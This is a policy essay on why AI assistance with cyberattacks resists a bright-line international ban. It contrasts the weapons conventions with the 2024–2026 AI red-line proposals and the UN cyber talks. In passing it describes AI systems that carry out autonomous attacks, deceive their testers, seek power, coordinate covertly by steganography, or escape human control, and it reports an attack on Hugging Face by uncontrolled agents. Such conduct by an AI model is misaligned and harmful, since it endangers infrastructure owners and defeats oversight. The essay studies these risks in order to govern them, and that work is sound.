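# Why AI help with cyberattacks resists a bright-line international ban

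## How the treaties on weapons of mass destruction draw their line

Since 2024, groups of scientists, former officials and campaigners have proposed international limits on what artificial intelligence (AI) systems may do or be used for. These proposals usually cover help with weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical) and help with cyberattacks. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, which records a meeting of 76 experts in London in December 2025, lists the two next to each other, using the label CBRN for the weapons because it adds radiological ones. Only the weapons entry corresponds to an existing ban. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), an appeal run by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, ties its weapons example to the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions but ties its cyber example to no treaty. Almost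 every state has renounced chemical weapons in writing, so a model that explains how to make a nerve agent contributes to something those states have already agreed to ban. Finding a flaw in a bank's software, however, might help either a thief or the bank.

### Bright lines and some vocabulary

A bright-line prohibition is a ban whose breach people can recognise without weighing costs and benefits case by case. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a bright line, whereas a law against careless driving requires a court to consider the weather, the traffic and what the driver was trying to do. To come close to a bright line, a treaty must define the object or act it bans, make a breach recognisable to outsiders, and exempt no one. If some parties are allowed to do what the treaty bans for others, every accusation becomes an argument about who acted and with what authority.

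Campaigners more often speak of "red lines", which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. The definition covers how severe the danger must be but not how precisely the prohibition must be worded, so a red line can easily be too vague to be a bright line.

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the maker has not yet issued a fix, usually because the maker does not know of it. The name refers to the zero days the victim has had to respond, according to Herbert Lin's *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, a chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

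Lin also distinguishes gaining access to a system from what the intruder does there. The exploit provides access, and a second component, the payload, then copies files or damages machinery. Victims who discover an intruder usually cannot tell which of the two will follow, because theft of secrets and preparation for sabotage can look the same until the payload runs. This makes it harder to recognise a breach of a ban.

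A dual-use tool serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. Exploits are dual-use because a company has to attack its own defences to find out whether they hold. Lin considers this kind of testing perhaps the most important beneficial use of cyber weapons.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available. A model that repeats a library textbook gives a trained chemist almost no uplift. The Future Society describes studies that measure uplift by comparing people working alone, people working with AI, and AI working by itself. It recommends these studies for judging whether a system can manipulate people, but the same design also works for weapons and hacking.

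### What the two conventions forbid

The Biological Weapons Convention, the older of the two conventions, opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, its members undertake never under any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons. They must destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, and take measures at home to prevent others from doing what the treaty forbids. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only the use of such weapons, so for half a century states could lawfully stockpile them.

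The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a similar core and adds explicit bans on using the weapons and on military preparations to use them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check compliance. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the OPCW has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in all. Neither convention lets a privileged group of members keep the weapons, and the words "under any circumstances" rule out the excuse that an enemy broke the ban first.

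So far this looks like a speed limit. The complication is in the word "weapon".

### The purpose test

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes. Read literally, that covers much of what a modern chemical plant handles. A simple list of banned substances would have outlawed ingredients that industry needs and missed any poisons not yet invented.

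The drafters therefore wrote a rule that forbids things according to their intended purpose, which treaty lawyers call the general purpose criterion. The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, explains that the convention prohibits the purposes and not the toxic chemical as such. Every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose. The OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out that the convention defines only the permitted purposes, which include industry, farming, medicine and protection against chemical attack, and that any other purpose is prohibited. The Biological Weapons Convention works in much the same way. Its first article covers germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

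Phosgene shows how this works. Both sides in the First World War used choking gases extensively, including phosgene. According to the OPCW's *Most traded scheduled chemicals 2022* (2022), it is also used to make polyurethanes, polycarbonate resins, medicines and insecticides. A firm breaks no rule by making phosgene to produce polyurethanes, but if the gas is loaded into artillery shells, both the gas and the shells are chemical weapons.

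The harder case is a firm that says it holds phosgene to make plastics but has ten times more than its plant could use. A second rule, which the OPCW calls the principle of consistency, requires the type and quantity of a chemical to fit the purpose its holder claims. Inspectors cannot observe a firm's intentions, but they can test its claim by comparing the amount it holds with its production schedule.

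A ban based on purpose can still count as a bright line in most of the cases that matter, because applying it requires evidence of purpose but no weighing of benefits against harms. The clearest cases are chemicals like sarin, a nerve agent with virtually no peaceful use, which nobody may make outside narrow exceptions such as medical research and protective work. Dual-use chemicals are harder to classify. *What Is A Chemical Weapon?*, a fact sheet the OPCW published in 2000, says that deciding whether a truly dual-use chemical is a weapon is "more difficult", and gives chlorine, phosgene and hydrogen cyanide as examples. The difficulty is in proving what the chemical was made for. An inspector who establishes that a state made phosgene for shells does not then have to ask whether the shells might do some good on balance, because the states that joined the convention settled that question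 for all such shells when they joined.

### The schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention includes lists of chemicals, called schedules, which inspectors use to decide where to look. The schedules are not the ban itself, and the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states outright that they do not define chemical weapons.

Schedule 1 lists chemicals that have little or no permitted use and that either have a history as weapons or are closely related to chemicals that do. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not produce in large commercial quantities. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks, dyes and cosmetics, and PreventionWeb's *Chemical Warfare Agents* notes that it is also a precursor of mustard agents, which blister the skin and lungs. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry may produce in bulk, such as phosgene.

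For Schedule 3 chemicals, the duties depend on tonnage. The *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3*, from NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, puts the threshold for declaring a plant site at 30 tonnes of a listed chemical a year and the threshold for inspection at 200 tonnes. A site that makes 25 tonnes of phosgene a year therefore has nothing to declare under this rule, but even a single cylinder of it is a chemical weapon if the owner intends to gas somebody with it. The thresholds determine where inspectors spend their time and don't affect what is lawful. Even chlorine, which is on no schedule, can be a chemical weapon, and the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* records that attackers have used it as one in recent years.

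The law uses a broad purpose test, while the inspections use a narrow list. People who propose limits on AI often want to use a single number or list for both.

### Helping is forbidden too

The clauses on assistance are probably the most useful for AI. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agree never to assist, encourage or induce anyone, in any way, to do what the convention prohibits. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention similarly agree not to help anyone make or acquire the weapons. "Anyone" includes terrorists and private firms as well as governments.

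A rule against AI help with chemical or biological weapons can therefore borrow nearly all of its content from the existing conventions. It doesn't need to define a chemical weapon, specify which countries may have one, or explain why helping is wrong. But the conventions don't provide a way to measure help. They bind states, and their drafters did not have in mind a company whose model answers chemistry questions from millions of strangers. A great deal of ordinary teaching is slightly useful to a poisoner, so someone has to decide how much uplift is too much, and that part of the rule will be a matter of degree. This gap is real but limited, because the dispute would be about how far a model advanced a forbidden project, not whether the project was forbidden.

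### Why the nuclear treaty is a weaker parallel

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons differs from the other weapons treaties, though people who invoke those treaties as a model tend to mention it alongside them. Its text, which UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* reproduces, separates nuclear-weapon states, defined as those that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, from all others. The treaty does not name the nuclear-weapon states, but five countries qualify: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and accept international safeguards on their nuclear material. The five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline, and keep their arsenals in the meantime.

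The assistance clause follows the same division. None of the five may transfer a nuclear weapon to any recipient, but the separate duty not to help with manufacture applies only to helping states without nuclear weapons. Read literally, the article leaves one nuclear power free to help another with a design.

Like a speed limit, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a well-defined object and a recognisable breach, but it allows five countries to have the weapons it denies to other members. An international rule that no AI model may help anybody design a nuclear warhead would go further than the treaty, because weapons laboratories in those five countries do that work without breaching it. Supporters of a cyber ban can take some encouragement from the treaty's survival. It has been in force since 1970, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995, so a prohibition can evidently last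 even with unequal terms. It helped that the drafters could use a cutoff date to define the permitted owners, and that a nuclear test is hard to hide.

### Chemistry and biology are dual-use as well

A weapons treaty can cover materials that have legitimate uses, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Triethanolamine, which goes into hand cleaners and car wax, is on Schedule 3. The OPCW brochure lists 49 such chemicals from Schedules 2 and 3, all traded widely enough that member states need help identifying them. The usual explanation for why cyber is different is that hacking tools have good uses as well as bad ones, but that alone does not make a cyber ban impossible.

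A further objection is that a treaty could apply a purpose test to code. Any program that can break into a computer would count as a weapon unless its holder had it for a permitted purpose, such as testing a system with the owner's consent.

An inspector can apply the principle of consistency to phosgene by comparing the number of tonnes with the claimed purpose. By the drafters' own logic, I think the principle would fail for exploits because a single working exploit is enough for either a test or an attack, and copying it takes no effort. The 
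problem would be the lack of a meaningful quantity to measure, rather than dual use as such.

The other problem is that a purpose test works only if states agree on which purposes to prohibit. Lin finds a settled consensus that whoever uses a biological weapon is in the wrong, but he finds the harm of cyber weapons to be "in the eyes of the beholder". His example is espionage, since each of two rival nations regards its own spying as beneficial and the other's as harmful. If governments added espionage to the list of permitted purposes, a large share of the intrusions that victims complain about would be lawful.

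Those who doubt that a bright line is possible for cyber therefore have to point to something beyond dual use. They make four claims, and each needs evidence of its own:

1. No treaty bans cyber weapons, so a ban on AI help with cyberattacks would have no agreed prohibition to borrow from.
2. Major powers keep offensive cyber programmes, that is, standing organisations for breaking into, spying on or disrupting other parties' computer systems, and would have to give them up or exempt them.
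3. Attack and defence need nearly the same skills, so a model that cannot help an attacker may be of little use to a defender.
4. "Major cyberattack" has no agreed threshold, whether in deaths, money or hours of outage.

The first of these matters less than the rest. No treaty banned the possession of biological weapons before 1972 either, and governments still wrote one.

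## The AI red-line proposals of 2024 to 2026

People who want an international rule against AI-enabled cyberattacks have no treaty to copy, so they have had to draft the rule from scratch. Their proposals since 2024 forbid AI systems to help people with weapons of mass destruction, but on cyberattacks they mostly forbid AI systems to act on their own.

Three proposals show the difference. The *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as the Beijing statement, came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings of leading scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, and its organisers have since expanded the examples on its website. The London meeting that The Future Society recorded in December 2025 was a closed session of the Athens Roundtable,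 a recurring conference on AI and the rule of law.

| Proposal | On weapons of mass destruction | On cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| IDAIS | No system may substantially increase anyone's ability to design the weapons, or violate the biological or chemical convention | No system may be able to carry out autonomous attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | No deployment of systems that facilitate development of the weapons or violate the two conventions | No "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, with three minimum cases |
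| The Future Society | No answers that can assist malicious actors in developing the weapons | No models capable of hidden communication; strict limits on outside models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure |

### The Beijing statement

The difference matters most when a person carries out the attack. Suppose a criminal asks a model for a way into a hospital's network. The model finds a flaw and writes a working exploit, and the criminal uses it to lock the patient records. The model supplied nearly all the skill, but the Beijing cyber clause does not cover the attack because a human executed it. If the criminal had asked for help with a nerve agent instead, the weapons clause would have applied as soon as the model substantially improved his ability to design one, even if he never made any.

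IDAIS gave no reason for including autonomous cyberattacks but not AI help for human hackers. The signatories called their list "non-exhaustive" and promised to build on it, so the omission doesn't show that they thought such help was harmless. They probably left it out because they were mainly worried about losing control of AI. Their other red lines concern systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, or deceive the people who test them, and an autonomous cyberattack fits that list better than a human hacker using AI.

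The clause is hard to apply even to autonomous attacks. Under it, no system should "be able to" execute them, so it restricts capability. A security firm might build an agent that breaks into a bank's computers with the bank's consent and reports what it found. The same agent could break into another bank without consent, so on a literal reading the clause bans the firm's product. If the clause instead covered only attacks that caused actual losses, nobody could identify a violation until the victims had added up the damage. The signatories seem to have intended the literal reading, because they wanted developers to demonstrate in advance that their systems would not cross the lines. An evaluator would therefore have to watch an agent attack a simulated network, where nobody loses money, and estimate what a real victim would have lost.

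The estimate must then count as "serious". A loss of $200,000 could close a small clinic but would barely affect a large bank. To apply "equivalent harm", someone must also judge how much money corresponds to, say, a day without ambulance dispatch. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) refers to the recent cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. That attack meets the first half of the Beijing clause. Whether it meets the second half depends on who values the damage and what figure they would call serious.

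The weapons clause also contains a vague word, "substantially", but regulators applying it would only have to judge how much the model helped. For the cyber clause, they would have to decide how autonomous the system was, how large the loss would be, and how to put a monetary value on other harms.

### The Global Call and its three minimum cases

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed the short appeal, including 15 winners of the Nobel or Turing prizes. The organisers give the cyber and weapons clauses as examples in a separate list of questions and answers. There they warn that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific red line, and that scientists and diplomats would have to settle the definitions. It would be unfair to judge the examples as finished treaty text, but they show where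 the drafting gets difficult.

The weapons example is short and, if anything, too broad. It would prohibit deploying systems that "facilitate" the development of such weapons. Because it doesn't include the word "substantially", it could cover ordinary chemistry teaching. The cyber example would prohibit the uncontrolled release of "cyberoffensive agents", AI systems that can carry out attacks, if they can disrupt critical infrastructure such as power and water.

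The meaning of "uncontrolled" is clear at the extremes. A company keeps control of an agent if it runs the agent on its own servers, checks who its customers are and can cut them off. Someone who posts a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download has permanently given up control, because nobody can recall the copies. Many commercial models fall in between, because anyone with an email address can use them but filters block some requests. An intelligence service that builds an attack agent for its own staff has not "released" it, so a government could sign this text and continue its own hacking. This makes the ban much narrower, and probably much easier to sign.

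The organisers then list three things that the prohibition must include "at minimum".

**Mass social engineering by novices.** Social engineering means tricking people instead of machines, for instance with an email that imitates the payroll department and asks for a password. The example covers attacks in which novices could use AI to collect login details at scale. It is the only one of the three examples that clearly covers assistance. An uplift study could test for this by counting how many passwords beginners obtain from consenting volunteers with and without a model. Somebody would still have to decide whether a teenager who has watched a few hacking tutorials is a novice, and how many passwords amount to "scale". A red line based on this example would also cover some legitimate work, because companies train their staff with fake scam emails, and a model that writes good ones can also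 write real ones.

This case covers little of what people usually mean by hacking. It would not include a model that helped only experienced attackers, by cutting the time to write an exploit from a month to a day.

**Autonomous attacks on hardened infrastructure.** The second case covers agents that carry out a "full kill-chain" attack, meaning every stage from scouting the target to doing the damage, against "hardened" critical infrastructure. It is probably the easiest of the three to test, since evaluators can build a mock power station and see how far the agent gets. But the example doesn't define "hardened", and the word excludes poorly defended targets. An agent that could shut down a rural water plant with old equipment and default passwords, but not a well-defended power station, would fall outside this case, although losing water would hurt the town as badly as losing power. The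 general wording might still cover that agent, since it refers to critical infrastructure without requiring that it be hardened. The word "full" leaves another gap, because a developer could hand one late step to a human operator and argue that the attack was no longer autonomous.

The third case covers the discovery and exploitation of zero-days at a pace that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This compares how fast a model finds and uses flaws with how fast defenders fix them. If hospitals take ninety days to install fixes, a given model might cross the line, and if they cut that to two days, the same model might be lawful again. Because the defenders' speed isn't a property of the model, a developer could not tell whether its model crosses the line by testing the model alone. The wording also doesn't say whether a human may direct the work, so a determined reader could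 stretch it to cover help for skilled attackers, but the test it sets is pace.

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an OECD.AI post supporting the campaign, responds to complaints of this sort. It accepts that a red line has to be precise enough for someone to test whether a system will cross it. It recommends first marking out behaviour that is definitely acceptable and behaviour that is definitely not, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them until it is negligible. It works through "power-seeking" as a hard example and suggests that self-replication would be easier, because copying is an identifiable action.

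This is a sensible method, and cyber has clear cases to start from. Helping a hospital update its own server is acceptable, and an agent that blacks out a city without instructions is not. But much ordinary work lies between these cases. When an unidentified user asks for a working exploit for a known flaw, the request looks the same whether it comes from a security tester or a thief, and studying more such requests won't reveal which one sent it. The post's example for biology is a rule that AI systems must refuse all requests for help with biological weaponisation, whatever the user says. An equivalent rule for breaking into computers would be as easy to write, but it would block the people whose job is to test their employer's defences.

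### What the Athens Roundtable recorded

The participants in the Athens session were well placed to write a better cyber clause. They came from 16 countries and included staff of the OECD and UNESCO, national AI safety and security institutes, and the companies that build the most advanced models. They met under a rule against attributing remarks to individuals, which usually makes officials franker.

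The participants named help with cyberattacks as a danger but did not make it a red line. The Future Society lists "Cyberattack Planning & Execution Uplift" first among its unacceptable cyber risks, and an annex adds the "facilitation" of large-scale attacks. The two red lines in the cyber chapter cover other risks. One would ban models capable of steganography, the hiding of messages inside innocent-looking text, so that AI systems could not secretly coordinate with each other. The other would strictly limit outside models' access to sensitive national or company data and infrastructure until auditors have checked the models. A rule in a separate chapter on critical infrastructure would forbid advanced models to run power grids or water systems without human intervention. That rule would apply to utilities that install AI but not to criminals who use AI to attack them.

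The steganography ban was probably easier to write because few legitimate users need two AI systems to exchange hidden messages, whereas a ban on uplift would greatly hinder defenders.

The weapons discussion immediately produced a red line that would strictly forbid AI systems to give information or instructions that can help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Several participants also argued against negotiating a new treaty because it might turn out weaker than the existing ones. They wanted lawyers to bring cases that would lead courts to apply the existing conventions to AI, an option that people working on cyber did not have.

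The weapons line has defects too. One suggested safeguard would stop models from generating formulas or molecular structures that someone could use to make such weapons. Applied literally, it would stop a model from stating the formula of phosgene, which is in ordinary chemistry textbooks. The participants also thought that US-China rivalry and the weapons' strategic value would discourage states from extending the existing agreements. Even so, narrowing the safeguard would not reopen debate about the ban's purpose.

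The missing cyber red line is only modest evidence that AI help with cyberattacks resists a bright-line ban. The Future Society warns that its red lines do not represent full consensus, only ideas that gathered "notable support" in discussion groups. With more time or a different note-taker, a group might have recorded one. Still, the absence carries some weight because a ban on uplift was the obvious red line to write after naming uplift as a risk.

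### Agreement on a domain is not agreement on a line

Supporters of red lines say the world is closer to agreement than all this suggests. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* report that they held six workshops in five countries within six months, and that the same six domains came up independently each time. One was offensive cyber capabilities. The others were help towards chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. Representatives of the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan and others took part.

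The word "independently" is probably too strong, since the same campaign convened the workshops and people who attend a meeting on AI red lines tend to know the usual list. The Athens session, one of the six, also arranged its results under seven headings. But there is no reason to doubt the basic finding that people from many countries regard AI-enabled cyberattacks as one of the worst risks. They agree on a domain, meaning a subject that a rule should deal with. A red line has to state what nobody may do, and two governments that both fear cyberattacks can still disagree about what that statement should say.

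*The Essential Convergence* (2026), from the Mumbai think tank Strategic Foresight Group, reviews what governments are already doing and makes the more ambitious case that countries as different as the United States, China, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates are moving towards similar ways of handling extreme AI risks. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy, which helped to launch the report, points to a recent sign of this in *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*. In May 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

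Offensive cyber capability is the first of the report's four categories of extreme risk, but the global compact that the report proposes leaves it out of its stated aims. According to ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence*, the compact aims to prevent "two ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that permanently escapes human control. The compact might still reduce cyber risk indirectly, since governments would test models before deployment and share reports of dangerous incidents, but neither safeguard specifies what a model must not do.

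The common ground the report finds is also mostly procedural. ICT4Peace reports that Sundeep Waslekar, the think tank's president, said at the launch that countries could agree on a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 for deciding which models are high-risk. The figure refers to the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is precise, but it doesn't directly measure whether a model can hack into a power station. Waslekar also suggested common testing standards and a shared register of dangerous incidents. These measures could provide the evidence needed to draw a red line on cyberattacks, and states could adopt them without agreeing on where that line should be.

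*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives a less hopeful picture of the same trend. It covers the laws, strategies and guidance of 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier AI developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions it identifies are in binding law. Prohibitions on what a person or firm does with an AI system are nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what the system can do, so authorities generally have to wait for harm before they can act. A ban on using AI for cyberattacks would add little to ordinary laws against hacking. The proposals in the table mostly restrict what systems can do, and even countries that already regulate AI have few rules of that kind to copy.

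The best argument that a ban is feasible may be that it could start without every country. The campaign points to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which smaller powers and civil society groups pushed through although the largest military powers refused to join. Strategic Foresight Group adds that countries which only import AI can set conditions for the systems sold in their markets, and developers who want those customers would have to comply. This leverage doesn't depend on Washington or Beijing. But an importing country that wanted to make cyber safety a condition of sale would still have to define "uncontrolled" and "hardened" for developers.

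### What governments did in 2026

Under the campaign's timetable, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance would set out clear and verifiable red lines in an outcome document in July 2026. By the end of the year, either the General Assembly would welcome those lines in a resolution and invite negotiations, or a group of willing states would start negotiating a treaty.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. IISD reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, named red lines as one of his four priorities there, alongside safety, capacity and transparency. But the co-chairs included neither red lines nor cyberattacks among the four areas where they saw views converging, according to UN ODET's *UN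 Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Those areas were the promise of AI and its wider implications, the gap between countries that have the means to build it and those that don't, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

When people at the Dialogue talked about red lines, they often meant human rights protections. eTrade for all reports that panellists called for human rights principles to become concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* lists the prohibitions that civil society groups asked the chairs to record: biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, lethal force, and AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The list includes these weapons threats even though it appears in the report's section on human-rights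 accountability, but it omits cyberattacks.

In September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which somewhat resembles the ministerial statement the campaign had hoped for. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 political leaders back it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa. The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France are not among them. The signatories want mandatory testing before deployment, and they ask UN members to explore a new institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds. The statement does not define any thresholds and is not binding. InfoCom reports that the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, named biological weapons made with the help of AI and cyberattacks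 by AI agents as his worries, which repeats the pattern of the Beijing statement.

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for any rule on advanced models, disagree about whether the UN should have a role at all. In February the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against a UN scientific panel on AI, which 117 states supported, and a US diplomat said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to AP (2026). In the Security Council in September, the US representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese side called for limits and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

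The General Assembly can pass a resolution on a specific AI danger. OKdiario's *Mexico achieves an unprecedented victory at the UN* (2026) reports that 118 states backed a Mexican resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons, with nine against and 44 abstentions. The narrow subject helps, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and AI in their command has no civilian use.

On 24 November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, adopted a different kind of AI resolution, proposed by Russia, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. It supports the UN's scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). It calls for wider access to AI in developing countries and opposes monopoly by a few firms and states, and it expressly excludes military uses, according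 to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026). The full Assembly is due to consider it in December. Even if it passes with a large majority, it will not give the campaign a list of forbidden uses, let alone one that covers cyberattacks.

On 23 November, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That one-year period would end almost eleven months after the campaign's deadline. The summit's call to action, as Xinhua describes it, urges governments and investors to put more money into AI capacity in the Global South. The next Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027.

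## The United Nations talks that produced norms but no ban on cyber weapons

The UN has only recently taken up AI, but its members have argued about cyber weapons since 1998 and still have no treaty banning them. The lack of a cyber treaty doesn't by itself rule out a ban on AI help with cyberattacks, since the ban on owning biological weapons had no precedent either. The prospects for an AI ban depend on why the cyber treaty is missing. If the cause is mainly distrust between Russia and the United States, better relations might remove it, but if the cause is the technology, an AI ban would probably meet the same obstacle.

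### From a Russian resolution to voluntary norms

Russia proposed the first UN resolution on information technology and international security in 1998. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, which was easy because it asked governments for their views and prohibited nothing. In 2011 Russia published a draft convention on "international information security". NAIIS, a Russian association for information security, argues in *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) for new binding obligations that draw on the concept of such a convention. It hopes these obligations would help stop malicious software from spreading.

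The United States and its allies distrusted the phrase "information security" because they were worried about attacks on computers and networks, while the Russian term also covered the ideas people spread through them. They feared that a treaty on those terms would license censorship, and Russia's later proposals suggest that they had reason to. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, Moscow wanted a UN cybercrime treaty that covered "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", but the treaty it got was about hacking and fraud. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Russian diplomat put satellite internet on a list of cyber threats for the UN to discuss, partly because, he said, outsiders had used it to incite protests. A company that gave protesters an internet connection might violate a treaty based on that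 list.

Western governments also argue that states already have most of the law they need. At one session of a UN working group, the United States, Canada and Australia opposed wording about using information technology for "exclusively peaceful purposes", according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session*. They pointed out that armies already use the technology in armed conflicts and wanted the laws of war to govern that use.

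Applying the laws of war to cyber weapons treats them very differently from chemical ones. Those laws require an army to aim at military targets and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. An army that disables an enemy's radar with malicious code might comply with them, but gassing the radar's crew would break the Chemical Weapons Convention however carefully the army aimed. EU members insist that applying these laws doesn't legitimise cyber warfare, and the laws do restrain armies that would hack anyway. Still, a government that says the laws apply accepts that some cyberattacks are lawful, so it can't ask AI developers to treat every cyber weapon as forbidden.

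The two sides settled for norms. According to Kommersant, Russia initiated both the UN group of government experts that began work in 2004 and the working group open to all members that began in 2019. In 2015 the experts agreed on eleven non-binding norms of responsible state behaviour. Under one, states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure, and under another, they should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and techniques. The second is probably the closest the UN has come to a rule against helping attackers, but it doesn't define a malicious tool.

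The last working group finished in July 2025. According to IISD's summary, its final report repeats that voluntary norms can reduce the risks to peace and, on AI, mainly notes the need to secure AI systems and their training data. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts as a major outcome the creation of a permanent UN forum, which its members call the Global Mechanism.

### What the Global Mechanism did in 2026

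The new forum spent its first months on procedure. At its opening session in March, it elected Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Iran and Russia then asked for changes to the agenda, and the session ended without an agreed agenda, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

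Members also disagreed over which outside organisations could attend. Hakmeh and Kaspar report in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (2026) that states blocked 50 of the 92 that applied, and that Russia alone objected to 43. Any one state can block an organisation without giving a reason. Kommersant reports that European countries rejected some Russian groups. The excluded organisations included security companies and universities, whose staff could have helped diplomats define a cyber weapon.

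At the first full meeting, from 20 to 24 July, Russia and several other countries called for legally binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, wanted the rules to stay voluntary. The machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026) shows that opposition also came from outside the West. South Korea said existing law was sufficient, and Israel saw no need for a new instrument. The Pacific Islands Forum warned against adding obligations before small states had the lawyers to apply existing ones.

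Kiribati's delegate gave the most practical reason for waiting. Her country had sent three people, who between them handled its cybersecurity policy, incident response and legal work. They had already spent three years in negotiations on the UN cybercrime convention, after which "our networks at home were not one day better defended". She said her position was about "sequence", not opposition. Cameroon and Malawi also said they would consider binding rules if states first showed that existing law had gaps.

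Pakistan came closer to asking for a ban. At an earlier sitting, according to the United Nations transcript, it called for "regulatory guardrails" on offensive cyber capabilities and said hospitals, energy and water must be off limits in peace and war. But "guardrails" could mean almost anything, and in the same speech Pakistan asked for limits on disinformation, the subject that makes Western governments suspicious of a treaty.

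Speakers mostly discussed AI as a danger. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned that it would increase the speed and scale of cyber operations and the harm they could do. China's delegate complained that Western countries were discussing the attack and defence abilities of the most advanced models "in a narrow circle", and he wanted all interested states to take part. He also accused one unnamed country, clearly the United States, of building AI into its strategy for offensive cyber operations. China asked for a discussion but did not propose a rule. Neither Kommersant nor NAIIS mentions any state proposing treaty text or an AI clause at the meeting. The new Russian initiative that NAIIS describes was a plan for cyber exercises under UN auspices.

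Elsewhere, Russia and China have proposed adding AI-related offences to the UN Cybercrime Convention, as Anjum and Abdalla (2026) describe in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI, along with extremism and offences involving historical content. China's would make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Such a clause would punish people for what they publish, so it would not cover a model that writes an exploit for an attacker.

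Smaller groups of the Global Mechanism are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA. If one of them drafted a ban, the Mechanism would still have to adopt it by consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026) warns that progress will slow if members take consensus to mean unanimity. Any state with hackers of its own could then block the draft.

### Vaynman and Volpe's two variables

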